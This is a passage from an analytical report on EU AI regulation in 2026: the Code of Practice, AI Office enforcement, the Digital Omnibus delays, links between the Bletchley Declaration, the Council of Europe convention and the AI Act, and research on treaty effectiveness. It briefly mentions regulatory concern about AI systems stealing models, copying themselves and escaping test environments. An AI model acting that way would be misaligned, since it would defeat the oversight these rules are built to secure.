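| All three | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None | Meta, and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |

Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to other parts, especially the one on copyright. The Act's underlying duties still apply to both companies despite their refusals. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

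Like the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, the Code lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the Code, however, the AI Office can reject a company's reasoning if it falls short of Article 55.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). For the first year it could only talk to providers and receive their notifications. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

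The Commission still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, it can send a formal request for information. Under the current text of *Article 91*, published by the European Commission, the request must state its purpose, the information required, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The provider must then give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

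If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these proceedings. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes them as combining broad powers of access with tightly structured rights of defence. A company can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

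Fines for model providers can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. Above 500 million euros in turnover, the 3% limit applies, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could pay up to 600 million. If a quarter of its sales were in Europe, losing that market would cost it 5 billion euros in revenue a year. An order to leave the market is therefore a much greater threat to a large developer than a fine, although the Commission would find it harder to justify.

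#### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August 2026. Virkkunen said in an interview published on 26 August that it had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman confirmed the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

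These statements place the requests between 24 and 26 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives the date as Monday, 24 August, which fits the Commission's account. Some coverage appeared later, including Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) on 1 September, but the companies already had the requests by then.

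The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with outside safety recommendations. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

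The wider group of more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not responding.

#### From questions to sanctions

The Commission soon sharpened its public warnings. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which was true of the rules on general-purpose models but not of the postponed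 rules on high-risk systems.

By November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, it asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders that month wanted the Commission to move to evaluations if the answers were inadequate, and then to fines and removal from the market.

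The early record supports part of the case for regional law. Within a month of gaining its powers, the Commission had asked companies on three continents questions they were legally required to answer. No declaration or treaty on AI has given a regulator that power. The record does not yet show that the Commission would remove a leading American model from the European market.

### How the EU loosened the Act in 2026

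The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
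| Machine-readable marks on content from systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The law firm Cooley attributes the longest delay mainly to late technical standards. The Act sets general requirements, such as suitable data and human oversight, and relies on European standards to turn them into specifications that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Because those standards were not ready, companies would have had to prove compliance without them and might have had to repeat the work later.

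In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for even more, a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making European industry less competitive. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU institutions call the result simplification without deregulation, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, an explanation by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

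Opponents of the delay had objected before the Commission proposed it. Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation* reports that 31 organisations, including the rights groups Article 19 and EDRi, wrote to Virkkunen in September 2025 asking for the Act to take effect on time. Because of the delay, someone unfairly rejected by a recruitment system in early 2027 can still use laws on discrimination and data protection, but cannot rely on the Act's high-risk requirements for the system's data, records and oversight.

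Legislators also made lasting changes. They softened a duty to ensure staff understand the AI they use, and moved most AI in machinery from the Act's high-risk rules to the EU's machinery law. But they rejected a Commission proposal to let some providers avoid registering systems they had judged not to be high-risk. The Omnibus also added the ban on generating sexual images without consent.

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses but not the duties on general-purpose models. It strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the office's new powers include inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues.

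The Omnibus weakens the common criticism that binding law cannot keep up with technology, since legislators changed the Act in about eight months. But they can weaken a rule as quickly as they correct one, and companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare for December 2027. The missing standards justified some delay, but a further postponement would be much harder to defend once the standards are ready.

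### Limits of the Act

#### Activities outside its scope

The Act mainly governs what companies put on the EU market. A developer could train a dangerous model in another country and use it only there without having any duties under Article 55. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. This exclusion has led to a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

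The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. Member states kept responsibility for national security when they gave the EU its powers. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the hospital version still has to comply. The Council of Europe convention has similar exclusions, so neither of Europe's binding instruments on AI covers purely military systems.

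#### Reliance on providers' own reports

The Act depends heavily on information from the companies it regulates. A provider calculates its own training compute, runs most of its own tests and decides when an event is serious enough to report. This is why the groups behind the November open letter wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims itself.

The AI Office has other sources of information. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. The Commission can also demand access to the model and test it, but it needs qualified staff to do this. Of the office's 140 employees in spring 2026, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

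The think tank Pour Demain considers the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement and helped write the open letter, so it is not neutral. Even so, 40 people would struggle to check several frontier developers closely while also answering incident reports and complaints.

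#### Products withheld from Europe

A developer can also avoid the Act by keeping a product out of the EU. Companies have withheld or delayed products there under other EU laws. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most other countries, after questions from Ireland's data protection authority. In 2024 Meta kept its first Llama models that could process images out of the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation, and Apple postponed its new AI features there, citing a competition law. These cases show that a threat to withhold products is credible, but they are little evidence of the AI Act's own effect, because its duties on models had not yet begun.

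Supporters can reply that a safety law should cause some delays. If a developer cannot show that a model's risks are acceptable, Europeans may be better off without the model. A delay caused only by paperwork is harder to defend, because European companies go without a useful tool that their foreign competitors have.

The problem is more serious for models that help defend computer systems. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Virkkunen said that from August requests for access to models would be mandatory where necessary. That power applies only if a provider offers its model in the EU. Otherwise, European authorities have to rely on the provider's goodwill to study the model, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against European networks.

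## How the declarations, the convention and the AI Act affect one another

The European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, adopted the AI Act and ratified the Council of Europe convention. Some phrases appear in more than one of these texts, although the texts differ greatly in legal force. Governments can use a declaration to prepare a law or fill in its details, but also to postpone the law or argue that it is unnecessary.

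### Alternatives, complements and antagonists

Scholars long described hard and soft law as either alternatives or complements. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) added a third relation, in which states use one to undermine the other.

- **Alternatives:** States choose one form over the other. They tend to choose hard law where cooperation brings large benefits and cheating would do great harm, and soft law where the facts are uncertain or many governments have to agree.
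- **Complements:** States use one form to build on the other. A declaration can lead to a treaty, and guidelines can add detail to a treaty that already exists.
- **Antagonists:** A state that dislikes a rule promotes a competing text in order to weaken it.

Legal texts have no aims of their own, as Shaffer and Pollack point out, so their effect on one another depends on how states and other actors use them. Antagonism is likely when states disagree strongly about the terms of cooperation and several international bodies deal with the same subject. The disagreement gives states a reason to attack a rule, and the overlapping bodies give them a place to do it.

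| | Weak disagreement over terms | Strong disagreement over terms |
|---|---|---|
| **One isolated body** | Complements | Possibly antagonists, but with few opportunities |
| **Several overlapping bodies** | Possibly complements, though coordination is harder | Probably antagonists |

Disagreement over terms is a different problem from cheating. Suppose the EU and the United States both want one worldwide rule for AI developers. A shared rule on testing is worth 3 to the EU and 2 to the United States, a shared rule on disclosure is worth 2 to the EU and 3 to the United States, and separate rules are worth 1 to each. Once they share a rule, neither gains by leaving it, so penalties matter little. But each does one point better under its preferred rule than under the other's, so each looks for a forum where it can get its preferred rule adopted.

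Governments did this, for example, in a dispute over films and television during the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. The EU wanted an exception for culture, and the United States wanted open markets. Neither fully succeeded. Countries could keep their audiovisual markets closed, but they agreed to further rounds of talks on opening trade in services.

The EU then turned to bodies where it had more support. In 2000 European governments adopted a Council of Europe declaration on cultural diversity. UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a worldwide declaration a year later and a convention in 2005, which 148 countries supported and only the United States and Israel opposed. The convention affirms each state's right to subsidise and regulate its own culture. But its parties mostly promise their "best efforts", and no tribunal can impose a settlement, so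 Shaffer and Pollack regard it as soft law in the form of a treaty.

The two declarations complemented the convention by preparing the way for it. Together, the three texts gave governments a competing set of principles to cite against the WTO's rules. *Hard versus Soft Law in International Security* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2011) describes how soft law was used similarly in disputes over nuclear weapons and humanitarian intervention, making basic rules less clear.

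In *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Shaffer and Pollack answer an objection from the legal scholar Margaret de Guzman. She argues that new international law often begins when states act against the accepted reading of the old law, so some antagonism is a normal part of legal change. Shaffer and Pollack accept that there is no clear line between developing the law and sabotaging it, but maintain that some governments want to adjust a rule while others reject the principle behind it.

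In Shaffer and Pollack's theory, soft and hard law come into conflict when several bodies deal with the same field and governments disagree about it. The summits, the G20, the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the EU all deal with AI, but the amount of disagreement varies by topic. Governments have little reason to fight over the definition of an AI system, while the United States and the EU are far apart on how strictly to regulate developers, most of which are American. On this theory, soft and hard law should therefore work together on definitions and conflict over developers' duties.

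### The Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act, clause by clause

The table compares the Bletchley Declaration with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, using the final text that the Council of the European Union published. The strictest of these rules apply only to models with systemic risk.

| Aim | Bletchley Declaration | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Developers of unusually powerful systems have a strong responsibility to make them safe, including through testing | Article 55: providers must carry out and document adversarial testing | Binding |
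| Evaluations | Developers should evaluate their systems, and governments should develop suitable measures | Article 55: providers must evaluate models with standardised, up-to-date methods | Binding |
| Transparency about plans | Encourages openness about plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities | Article 53: providers must document testing and its results, and give this to regulators on request | Binding towards regulators; no duty in these articles to publish the plans |
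| Misuse | Warns of intentional misuse | Recital 110 repeats the warning; Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks | Repeated, and binding through the general duty |
| Loss of control | Warns of unintended problems of control | Recital 110 repeats the warning; Articles 51 to 56 do not name this risk | Repeated, and binding only through the general duty |
| Scientific cooperation | Governments resolve to support an inclusive international research network | No matching duty | Omitted |

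The Act is strongest on what a company can do by itself, such as testing a model, and has no counterpart to the governments' promise to do research together. The Bletchley agenda is mostly for governments to carry out, while these articles of the Act mainly bind companies. Only six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are EU members, and the Act gave the other 22 governments no new duty to build up their own expertise or write policies on frontier AI.

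The general duty leaves gaps on misuse. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, finds that the Act addresses some malicious uses directly and leaves others to different EU laws, national laws or international initiatives. The Bletchley governments left each country to choose its own policies, so a risk that the Act leaves to international initiatives may not be covered by any binding rule.

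#### What the dates show

The order of events rules out the simplest story, in which governments made a promise at Bletchley and the EU then turned it into law. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. European Sources Online gives the later steps:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament endorses its negotiating position |
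| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach an informal agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the agreement |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act |

In June 2023, before the Bletchley Declaration, the European Parliament proposed legally requiring developers of "foundation models" (the term then in use) to identify and reduce risks.

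There is better evidence that the Act's drafters borrowed some wording. The Declaration warns of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains the same thirteen words and attributes the concern to "international approaches" without naming any. Much of the rest of the recital's list of risks, including models that copy themselves, closely matches a code of conduct that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023. The EU took part in both the G7 process and the Bletchley summit, so its officials knew both texts before the final negotiations on the Act.

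Recitals explain a law and help courts to interpret it, but they do not create duties. If a provider argued that loss of control was not a systemic risk, the Commission could cite Recital 110 in response, but it would still have to show that the risk met the definition in Article 3. That definition requires a significant impact on the EU market and a link to the abilities of the most advanced models.

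That definition also resembles the Declaration's description of the frontier. Article 3 describes "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Declaration uses the same phrase. No source shows that one text copied it from the other, and it is common enough that the two groups of drafters could have chosen it independently.

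### How soft law hardened

Hardening occurs when content from a non-binding text becomes part of binding law. It is easiest to document for the Act's definition of an AI system and harder for the duties on frontier developers.

#### The definition of an AI system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as the first document on AI agreed between governments. All OECD members and eight other countries support it, but it creates no legal duties.

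In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Article 3 of the Act uses the same phrase and most of the words around it, whereas the Commission's 2021 proposal relied on a list of programming techniques. Recital 12 says the definition should closely follow the work of international organisations, to give companies legal certainty and make it easier for countries to converge. The recital does not name the OECD, but the shared wording almost certainly came from the OECD definition.

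The OECD and the AI Act define an AI system slightly differently. The OECD adds in a separate sentence that systems vary in how autonomous they are and in how far they adapt after release. The Act puts both features into the definition itself, but provides only that a system "may" adapt. Software that stops learning once it is on sale can therefore still be an AI system under the Act.

The OECD's definition of an AI system helps officials talk about the same thing, while in the AI Act the definition determines whether a company's software falls under a law with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The Council of Europe convention uses nearly the same definition, so a government that has identified its AI systems for either the Act or the convention has already identified most of those covered by the other. Moving a definition like this from a non-binding text into binding law meets little resistance,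 because nobody gains much by keeping a different one.

#### "International approaches" and the Code of Practice

The Act also lets later soft law influence how companies comply. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and help with the drafting of codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches". The EU AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites this provision and lists international approaches among the drafters' sources, alongside industry practice and research on AI governance.

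The duty is weak because drafters have to consider international texts but can reject them, and the Act does not specify which texts count. If Britain secures its Manchester Compact, the AI Office could draw on its standards when it next reviews the Code, without any change to the Act. It could equally consider the Carolina Principles, in which G20 ministers favoured fewer new rules. However, the AI Office must aim to ensure that codes cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. An international text can change how a company carries out a safety test but cannot remove the duty to test.

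#### From the Seoul commitments to the Code

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came too late to shape Article 55, because companies announced them in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day the Council approved the Act in Brussels. The commitments could still influence the Code, which independent experts drafted over the following year. The relevant measures are in the safety and security chapter of the final Code, which contains 40 measures in total according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

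| Subject | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by the next summit | Adopt one and give the AI Office access to it |
| Acceptable risk | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | Set criteria for deciding whether systemic risks are acceptable |
| Risk above the limit | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable; otherwise take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model |
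| Outside experts | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess risks | Let independent experts evaluate the model in most cases |
| Publication | Tell the public how the company is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Publish summaries of the framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
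| Incidents | No reporting deadline | First report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm |

Under both texts, a company decides in advance how much risk is too much, tests its model against that limit, and holds the model back if it fails. The Code is stricter about outside experts and incidents. It gives regulators more information but is arguably weaker on publication. A company can give its full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only when necessary, so researchers and journalists may learn less.

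The Seoul text and the Code may both have drawn on frameworks of this kind that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, so the similarities do not prove that the Code's drafters copied the Seoul text.

The Seoul commitments did not fully become law either, because the Code is also voluntary. But a company that abandons the Code still has to satisfy the Commission that it meets Article 55, whereas abandoning the Seoul commitments only breaks a public promise. Meta accepted the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the Code, which is a small sign that companies treat similar promises differently once a regulator can rely on them.

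The Code could gain more legal force, because Article 56 allows the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. European technical standards are eventually meant to replace codes as the main route to compliance, and a company that follows a standard will be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers.

### How the EU carries out the convention through the AI Act

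When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it had to choose how to deal with private companies. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, the EU said it would apply Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the convention's substantive duties, to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It will do so "through the implementation" of the AI Act, and other EU laws may also contribute.

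A company that already complies with the Act should therefore notice little change when the convention enters into force. It changes more for governments. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states as well as its institutions. France and Germany have not signed the convention in their own names, but they will have to respect it where the EU has the power to act.

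The convention will also limit how far the EU can weaken the Act. If an amendment removed protections that the convention requires and no other EU law provided them, the EU would be in breach. The other parties could raise the matter at their conference, and lawyers could ask EU courts to read the amended Act in line with the convention as far as the Act's wording allowed.

This could matter sooner than the EU expected. The convention could enter into force as early as April 2027, about eight months before the Act's rules on high-risk uses begin to apply in December. During those months, the EU would be obliged to the other parties to address the risks of AI in recruitment or credit, but the main part of the law it named for this purpose would not yet be in effect. It would have to rely on its other laws. The convention's general wording probably allows this, but the EU's first report to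 the other parties would be harder to write.

The Act and the convention also differ in scope. The convention's general duties can apply to systems that the Act leaves in its lowest risk level. The convention also covers a system's whole life cycle, with an exception for some research, but the EU's declaration mentions companies that sell, supply or use AI systems and not those that develop them.

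Outside the EU, the convention applies to conduct that the Act cannot regulate. The Act does not cover, for example, how an Albanian ministry uses AI to assess Albanian citizens' benefit claims. If Albania ratifies the convention, it will have to give those citizens a way to complain. Albania signed in June 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and North Macedonia signed in the seven months before that. All of these except Armenia are official candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act if they joined. For them, the convention can be a first step towards adopting the Act, except for its rules on frontier models, which have no counterpart in the convention.

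The Act may even have weakened the convention by letting the EU accept a loose rule on private companies. In Shaffer and Pollack's terms, regional law was the EU's alternative to a strict treaty. People in countries with no such law lost the most from that compromise, although a stricter text might have kept some of their governments from joining.

### Britain's choice of principles before legislation

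Britain is a test case for whether non-binding agreements delay binding law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but in late 2026 the Labour government still had no such law. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, then proposed the Manchester Compact. According to Business Quarter, he intended to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated British AI bill.

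This order makes sense because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked British rules could more easily stay away. Common standards would also spare companies from running separate tests for Britain and the EU. The AI Security Institute is already working on proposed standards, and Parliament could later write them into law, much as the EU did with the OECD's definition.

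The main objection is that the order makes British law depend on other governments. G20 members normally decide by consensus, so any member that delays the Compact would also delay the British bill. Even if leaders agree the Compact in late 2027, ministers would have to draft a bill and take it through Parliament, and companies would expect time to prepare. A law might take effect in 2028 or 2029, and Britain has to hold a general election by August 2029.

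The EU worked on the Act while it took part in the G7 talks, the Bletchley summit and the negotiations on the convention, and it adjusted the Act's wording as each produced its text. Britain could likewise publish a draft bill in 2027 and leave technical details open until the Compact was ready. A draft would also show other governments what Britain meant by its principles.

Nothing on record shows that Burnham is promoting the Compact in order to weaken British legislation, which is what antagonism in Shaffer and Pollack's sense requires, so it would be unfair to call the Compact an attack on that legislation. The bill had also been missing for two years before anyone proposed the Compact, so most of the delay so far must have other causes. The Compact would itself delay the bill if the talks stalled and ministers kept waiting for them.

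### Voluntary commitments as an argument against law

Others have used soft law more directly to resist binding rules. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on the unfinished AI Act in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They opposed binding rules for foundation models, fearing that strict rules would hold back European developers, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without sanctions. All three had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions codes of conduct as one possible approach, but the timing does not prove that the Declaration gave them the idea.

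They did not succeed. The agreement of 9 December contained binding duties for these models, and codes of practice became a way to comply with those duties rather than a soft-law alternative to them.

Soft law can also put pressure on existing law. Shaffer and Pollack say that states that cannot repeal or outvote a rule they dislike often settle for a competing non-binding text. The G20 statement and the Carolina Principles partly fit that description, because the United States, which objects to European rules on its technology companies, hosted the meeting. But the EU also accepted the texts, which leave room for new regulation. The texts are better evidence of a disagreement than of a deliberate attempt to undermine the Act.

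If such texts weakened the Act, it would probably be through how officials apply it. Shaffer and Pollack argue that judges read unclear rules in light of their political context, including competing texts from other bodies. In food safety disputes, WTO judges came to give European regulators more discretion. The EU's Court of Justice is less exposed to this influence because a G20 statement has no standing in EU law. The Commission has more leeway, since it decides how much protection is "adequate" under Article 55 and whether to open a case, and it could cite international opinion as a reason for caution. The convention is more vulnerable than the Act because its wording is looser.

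Defenders of soft law reply that it usually makes later legislation easier. It gives governments a shared vocabulary, lets them try out rules before enforcing them, and makes binding duties less alarming to companies that already follow similar ones. Shaffer and Pollack note that the international agreements on the ozone layer and on bribery of foreign officials began with soft law and became binding after European governments were convinced. The OECD's definition of AI also moved from soft law to binding law, though on a smaller scale.

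These successes may not be typical. Shaffer and Pollack warn that studies of how soft law becomes hard rely too much on cases in which the United States and the EU agreed on what they wanted. The two currently disagree about binding duties for frontier developers, so the ozone example is a weaker guide here than it first appears.

Non-binding declarations can also become more difficult to negotiate when governments expect them to turn into binding rules. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that sets food standards, once worked mainly as a technical forum. After WTO judges began to use its standards in trade disputes, governments bargained over them much harder. Something similar could happen at AI summits if officials expect every sentence of a declaration to reappear in the EU's Code of Practice or in a British law.

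A fixed deadline reduces the risk that preparation turns into delay. The AI Act required the Code to be ready nine months after the Act entered into force, and allowed the Commission to write common rules if no adequate code was ready within twelve. Companies that disliked the Code therefore could not expect to escape regulation by dragging out the talks. The drafters missed the first date by about two months but met the second. Britain has not announced a date after which it would legislate without the Compact.

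## Whether binding agreements change what states do

People who argue for a treaty on frontier AI assume that governments behave differently once they are legally bound. No AI treaty is in force yet, so nobody can test this assumption on AI. Researchers have tested it on older treaties about trade, pollution, human rights and weapons, with mixed results.

### The review of 53 treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of what treaties achieve, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82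 of these gave enough detail for a combined analysis. That analysis covered 53 treaties.

The evaluations measured different outcomes, from trade flows to human rights ratings, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A high Z-statistic is strong evidence that a treaty had an effect, but the effect itself may be small. For example, an effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z of 4, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 gives a Z of 2.

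Treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman caution that many of these treaties have not been rigorously studied, so some may work even though no one has shown it. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the evaluations linked to poorer human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them.

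The team also compared four design features: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures, and enforcement, such as fines or expulsion. In fields other than trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in those fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

This advice rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many had enforcement mechanisms.

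| Field | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, only two of the 33 treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. If those two did well for some other reason, the apparent benefit of enforcement could disappear. The review also included no security treaty with enforcement, the kind of treaty that a binding limit on frontier AI would most resemble. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because exporters gain from open markets and press their governments to keep them open.

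The share of agreements found to have enforcement provisions also depends on how enforcement is defined. In a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, Koremenos (2012), *What's Left Out and Why?*, found punishment provisions in 46% of those on economics, 44% on human rights, 17% on security and 9% on the environment. Koremenos counts a right to complain to the UN Security Council as a punishment provision, whereas Hoffman's team looked for specific sanctions. Koremenos also argues that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment clause, although a state could gain a great deal by cheating. On this view, its members understand that they may punish violators anyway.

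Treaties negotiated by a few countries did better than those negotiated by many. Poirier and Hoffman think large groups gradually weaken the terms to reach consensus. Critics make the same complaint about AI declarations.

Effects were also larger when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Legal obligation can hardly explain an effect that early, since signature alone seldom binds a state. Poirier and Hoffman credit the negotiations, which bring officials together and attract campaigners and journalists. Negotiating a declaration could have some of the same effect. The larger effects at signing could also arise because governments sign when they have just changed their policy for reasons of their own.

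### The selection problem

States tend to join treaties that they already mean to keep. Suppose ten countries have decided to stop using a pesticide, and all ten then ratify a treaty that bans it. Every party complies, but the treaty has changed nothing. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) distinguishes these two effects: a treaty may constrain states by changing what they do, or merely screen them by separating those who are ready to comply from the rest.

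Von Stein examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The effect fell to 13 points when von Stein used a two-stage statistical model, which estimates what leads countries to accept the article and then accounts for it when estimating how they behave.

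Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the gap came from other changes in von Stein's model, especially how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they held those choices fixed, allowing for selection reduced the effect from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 points in the second. They then used matching, which compares each country that accepted the article with similar countries that did not, and found an effect close to the original one.

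They also argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government ratifies because it expects to comply, and when a crisis later tempts it to restrict payments, it tries harder not to because it has staked its reputation on the treaty. Both sides in this dispute found that the legal commitment had an effect and disagreed mainly about its size.

Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) used a kind of placebo test to show how much the unmeasured differences matter. It repeated 94 statistical analyses from 16 studies of subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture and literacy, and added one variable to each for whether a country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the GATT.

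Membership looked statistically significant in about a third of the analyses, whereas chance alone should have produced that result in nine or ten. Membership appeared to reduce torture and raise life expectancy by about 2%. In the same test, a treaty on trade in endangered species appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1%. The usual statistical corrections did not reduce the number of false results, and sometimes added new ones.

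The placebo test casts doubt on one of the more surprising findings in Hoffman's review, that the GATT reduced child labour. Trade could have had that effect, but so could other differences between the countries that joined and those that didn't. Hoffman's team combined existing studies, so any bias in them carried over into the review.

The synthetic control method also allows for selection. Researchers build an artificial twin for each member state, using a weighted mix of non-members that closely matches the member's record before the treaty. If the member's emissions then fall from 100 to 70 and the twin's from 100 to 90, the treaty accounts for 20 of the 30 points. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* applies this method to three protocols on air pollution. After ten years, countries that ratified them emitted 22% less sulphur dioxide, 18% less nitrogen oxides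 and 20% less of a group of organic pollutants than their twins.

These results count against the view that environmental treaties need enforcement to work. They also contradict Hoffman's review about the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides, which Down To Earth lists among the less successful treaties.

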